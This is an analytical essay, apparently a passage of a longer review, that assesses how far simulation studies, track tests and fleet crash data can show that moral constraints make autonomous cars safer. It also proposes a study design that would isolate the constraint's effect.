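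The city simulation provides no evidence about crashes because its model contains no collisions. Even the amoral car can drive through a crowd at 35 mph without ever hitting anyone.

The constrained car took no forbidden actions, but that isn't evidence of safety either. The linear program can only return a policy that meets the constraint, so the result just confirms that the code works. Svegliato and colleagues claimed that their method is accurate and easy to use, not that it reduces injuries. Compliance is more informative for EthicAR, because training can fail to produce a policy that meets a limit.

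### The choice of baseline

The amoral car in the city speeds because its reward counts only time. A company that sold such a car would be breaking the law, so a fairer baseline would keep to the speed limit. With the full list of forbidden states, a mile of city street takes 59 percent longer than it takes the speeding car, but only 13 percent longer than it takes a car that always drives at the limit. Any safety benefit would also be smaller against the law-abiding car, since much of it would come from obeying the speed limit.

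The Munich and Dresden studies each included a selfish car as well as a standard one, so readers can separate the effect of considering risk at all from the effect of considering other people's risk. The Munich figures below come from Geisslinger's later run with weights from his survey, and the EthicAR figures are for a cost limit of 0.6.

| Measure | Standard | Selfish | Ethical | Share of the improvement that the selfish car already achieves |
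|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, total harm | 28.68 | 15.54 | 15.21 | 98% |
| Munich, harm to vulnerable road users | 7.75 | 3.41 | 1.50 | 69% |
| EthicAR, risk to others | 0.398 | 0.099 | 0.071 | 91% |

The ethical Munich planner causes 47 percent less harm than the standard one but only 2 percent less than the selfish one. Almost all of its benefit over the standard planner therefore comes from avoiding crashes, not from its ethical principles. Those principles make a larger difference for pedestrians and cyclists, as their designers hoped.

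### Planners scored on their own estimates

Tolksdorf and colleagues scored their collective planner on the same risk cost it minimizes, so if the risk model is wrong, both the planner and its score will be wrong.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also recorded the average distance between the car and the nearest vehicle, which provides a partial check because it is not what the planner minimizes. The collective planner's average distance was within a quarter of a meter of the egoistic planner's in all three groups of scenarios, and in some cases it was shorter. Average distance is a crude measure, since a car can be safer at the same distance by driving more slowly. But it does not show a large change in safety to match the 8.4 to 22.3 percent fall in other road users' risk cost.

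Li and Okhrin also scored EthicAR with the formula used to train it, but they added a measure called time to collision, the time left before two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. In one left turn, the standard agent let this time fall to 0.4 seconds, and its risk score rose to 0.7. No collision followed, but this may well have been dangerous driving that ended safely by chance.

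Not every close call is dangerous, however. Goodall describes a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study that used sensors to detect near-crashes. Some drivers approached a stopped queue at high speed, then moved sharply into a turning lane. This safe maneuver often looked the same as a near-crash in the sensor data, so the researchers had to check video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm. A near-miss score therefore needs to be checked against real crashes before it is used as a substitute for them.

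### Traffic that does not react

In the Munich study and the one by Tolksdorf and colleagues, other road users follow fixed paths. A cautious car can look worse than it is because nobody brakes for it. It can also look better than it is, because on a real street pedestrians may learn that the car always stops and step out in front of it, and impatient drivers may overtake it where they shouldn't. Moral limits mostly make a car slow down, wait and give way, so their effect on safety depends heavily on how other people respond. Without a model of those responses, nobody can say whether the simulated benefit is too large or too small.

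### Perception without mistakes

None of the five simulations includes detection errors, the kind of failure that contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. Such errors may also affect some groups more than others. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite a finding that perception models fail to detect children at a rate about 20 percent higher than for adults. A planner that gives every detected person equal weight would then still protect children less, but a simulation with perfect perception would not show the difference.

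How realistic a simulator has to be depends on what it is used to study. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports that practitioners consider some simulators good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. It is therefore reasonable to leave perception out of an experiment on how a planner divides risk, but this becomes a problem when somebody uses the result to estimate injuries on real roads.

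### What lower speeds would do in a crash

Although the city model contains no collisions, its speeds allow a rough estimate of how bad a collision would be. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) gives a widely used formula for the probability that a pedestrian dies when hit at v kilometers per hour:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

The formula comes from German records of 2,127 pedestrians in crashes between 1999 and 2007. On a city street, the amoral car drives at 35 mph, while the car with the full list of forbidden states drives at 25 mph in light pedestrian traffic and 15 mph in heavy traffic. The table applies the formula to these speeds, first without braking and then with the same amount of braking as the Waymo car in Santa Monica, which slowed from 17 to 6 mph.

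| Speed before braking | Risk of death without braking | Impact speed after braking | Risk of death after braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | 13.8% | 31 mph | 8.4% |
| 25 mph | 3.6% | 19 mph | 1.6% |
| 15 mph | 0.9% | No impact | 0 |

If neither car brakes, a pedestrian hit by the amoral car in a crowd is about 16 times as likely to die as one hit by the constrained car. Braking widens the difference, because the same braking removes more speed from a slower car. This is a strong reason to expect a rule about speed near pedestrians to help.

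The risk of death in a collision is only half of a safety estimate. The expected number of deaths is that risk multiplied by the number of collisions, which the simulation doesn't provide. A slower car has more time to stop, which should reduce collisions, but it also spends longer on each street, and the rule can send it along different roads with different dangers. The net effect is probably fewer collisions, but the simulation can't measure it.

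The formula has limits of its own:

- It covers only deaths of pedestrians, so it leaves out injuries and everyone inside a vehicle.
- It uses impact speed, which is usually lower than the speed at which the driver was traveling. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) plots separate curves for the two, and a designer who confuses them will get the wrong risk.
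- It ignores the pedestrian's age, the shape of the vehicle and whether the car was swerving. *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025) describes research in which steering changed the forces on the pedestrian's head.
- It is unreliable at very low speeds. At zero it still gives a 0.1 percent risk of death.

### How much a run without crashes proves

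If a car's true chance of a collision is p per scenario, the probability that it completes n scenarios without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. A collision-free run of n scenarios is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any collision rate up to about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

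With EthicAR's 75 test scenarios, a run without collisions would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 4 percent. With 2,000 scenarios, the limit would be 0.15 percent, though this case is hypothetical because the Munich planners did crash. If each scenario covered a tenth of a mile, 4 percent would mean a crash every 2.5 miles and 0.15 percent a crash every 67 miles. In the 2009 American data that Goodall used, vehicles averaged about 160,000 miles per crash.

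The same rule applies to deaths. To show that a car's death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles, close to the recent American average, its developer would need about 250 million miles of driving without a death, or about 395 million with one death. Goodall reports a similar figure of 300 million miles without a fatal crash, based on 99 percent confidence and a rate of one vehicle in a fatal crash per 65 million miles. For crashes of any kind, his figure is 725,000 miles.

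A computer can simulate 250 million miles fairly quickly, but the rule of three accounts only for chance and assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the driving in question. Researchers often choose scenarios because they are dangerous, or because a database contains many of one type, as with the T-junctions that made up 80 percent of Tolksdorf and colleagues' sample. Running the same scenarios more times doesn't correct this bias or errors in the simulator.

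### From the simulator to a test track

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can miss failures that occur in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that don't, which creates false alarms.

Fremont and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving car in simulation and on a track in California. They built a detailed digital copy of the track and simulated the car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. Varying the pedestrian's timing gave 1,294 cases. In 2 percent of them, the center of the car came within 2.5 meters of the center of the pedestrian, which the researchers counted as unsafe. They then ran seven of these cases on the track with a real car, which used version 3.5 of the open-source driving software Apollo,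 and a dummy on a moving platform.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was good at finding dangerous cases. Both cases it marked as unsafe produced unsafe driving in at least two of their four runs. It was less accurate at predicting how close the car would come. In one case that it marked as safe, the minimum distance was 5.85 meters in simulation but 1.94 meters in one run on the track. In another, the distance varied from about 3 to 14 meters between runs.

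The results provide less evidence about false confidence, which matters more for a claim of safety. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. The simulator passed 98 percent of all cases, so if more than about 1.3 percent of those failed in reality, they would outnumber the failures that the simulator had predicted. Testing enough of the passed cases on a track would be slow, since eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs.

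Fremont and colleagues also examined why the six unsafe runs went wrong. In four, the planner switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking. In one, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A simulation with perfect perception could have reproduced the planning failures but not the detection failure that caused the only crash.

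More recent work suggests that adding real hardware to a simulation helps only in some forms. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares real-world driving with pure simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop simulation, and mixed reality, which combines physical and simulated elements. Only mixed reality reproduced the failures that occurred in real-world driving. This research shows how far simulated results might carry over to the road, but none of it compared a car with and without a moral constraint. Results could carry over differently for the two cars because they drive at different speeds and distances.

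### Testing the moral choices directly

Tang and colleagues test a car's moral conduct instead of its crash rate. They use metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering for problems without a known right answer. The tester changes one detail of a scenario and checks whether the program's response changes in the way it should. They propose four relations:

- If two scenarios differ only in someone's age, gender or similar traits, the car should drive identically in both.
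- If the car must hit a person or an animal, it should be less likely to hit the person.
- If one lane contains fewer people than the other, the car should cause no more casualties than the number in that lane.
- If the pedestrians in one lane are breaking traffic rules and those in the other are not, the car should be more likely to hit the rule-breakers.

The method was tested on the driving system built into VIRES VTD, a commercial simulator. The car's speed was set to 100 km/h (62 mph) near a crosswalk so that it couldn't stop. With a woman ahead and a girl in the left lane, the car tended to hit the girl. In another scene, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar.

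These examples don't establish that the system undervalues children or people. A program that steers around whatever is directly ahead would hit whoever stood in the left lane. Swapping the woman and the girl would test this explanation. Tang and colleagues describe typical violations but give no failure rates, so it is also unclear how often the system behaves this way.

The requirement to drive identically is too strict for many real systems. When Fremont and colleagues simulated the same pedestrian test five times, Apollo's paths differed by 0.2 to 0.4 meters on average. A fair test would repeat each scenario many times and compare how often the car hits each person.

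Some of the relations are also open to dispute. Tang and colleagues support the relation about rule-breakers with a survey in which 86 percent of respondents would hit a girl crossing on red to spare an elderly woman crossing on green. A car that follows D'Amato and colleagues' principles owes both the same duty of care, so it could fail the test. Passing would show that a car shares the testers' view of a dilemma, but not that it avoids dilemmas, because the testers chose the speed, which is the decision that matters most near a crosswalk.

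### What fleet crash rates can add

Driverless fleets avoid most of these problems, since their sensors make real mistakes and the people around them react. They also drive many miles. If Waymo's 1.5 million California rides in September 2026 averaged five miles each, the fleet drove about 7.5 million miles with passengers that month. At that rate, it would reach 250 million miles in almost three years.

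A fleet's crash rate doesn't isolate the effect of a moral constraint, because it reflects the whole system. A robotaxi can have fewer crashes than human drivers because it reacts faster, can't drive drunk, keeps to the speed limit or avoids difficult roads. The mix of roads can change even when the software doesn't, as it did when California barred Waymo from its freeways. To measure the constraint's effect, a company would have to compare, on the same kinds of trips, versions of its software with and without the constraint.

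### A study that would isolate the constraint

A better simulated study would compare three cars with the same sensors, prediction software and braking. The first would be an ordinary car that obeys traffic law and tries to avoid every collision. The second would add the moral constraint. The third would be the ordinary car, slowed until its trips took as long as the second car's. If the third car were as safe as the second, the benefit would come from lower speed in general and not from the moral rule, which is supposed to slow the car where it matters.

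The rest of the design follows from the weaknesses of the existing studies:

1. Sample scenarios in proportion to how often they occur, with extra dangerous ones that count for less in the totals. Include people whom the car can't see, such as a child between parked vehicles.
2. Use simulated road users who brake, swerve and take advantage of a cautious car, and repeat the test with several models of their behavior.
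3. Add realistic detection errors, including a higher rate of missed children.
4. Count collisions and estimate injuries with a model that none of the planners uses. Report passengers, people in other vehicles and vulnerable road users separately.
5. Fix the main measure and the number of runs in advance.
6. Repeat a random selection of cases on a track, including many that the simulator passed.

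The number of runs would be manageable. Suppose the ordinary car crashes in 1 percent of scenarios and the constraint halves that rate. The researchers would need about 4,700 independent runs with each car to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Running all the cars through the same scenarios could reduce that number.

A company could then assign the constraint at random to half of its fleet's trips. Deaths would be too rare to measure the effect. By the same calculation, detecting even a halving of a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles would take about 3.9 billion miles with each version. Detecting a halving in crashes of any kind, which occur once per 160,000 miles at Goodall's rate, would take about 7.5 million miles with each version, or roughly two months of driving for a fleet the size of Waymo's in California. Detecting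 a 10 percent reduction, which is more plausible for a rule that applies mainly near pedestrians, would take about 240 million miles with each.
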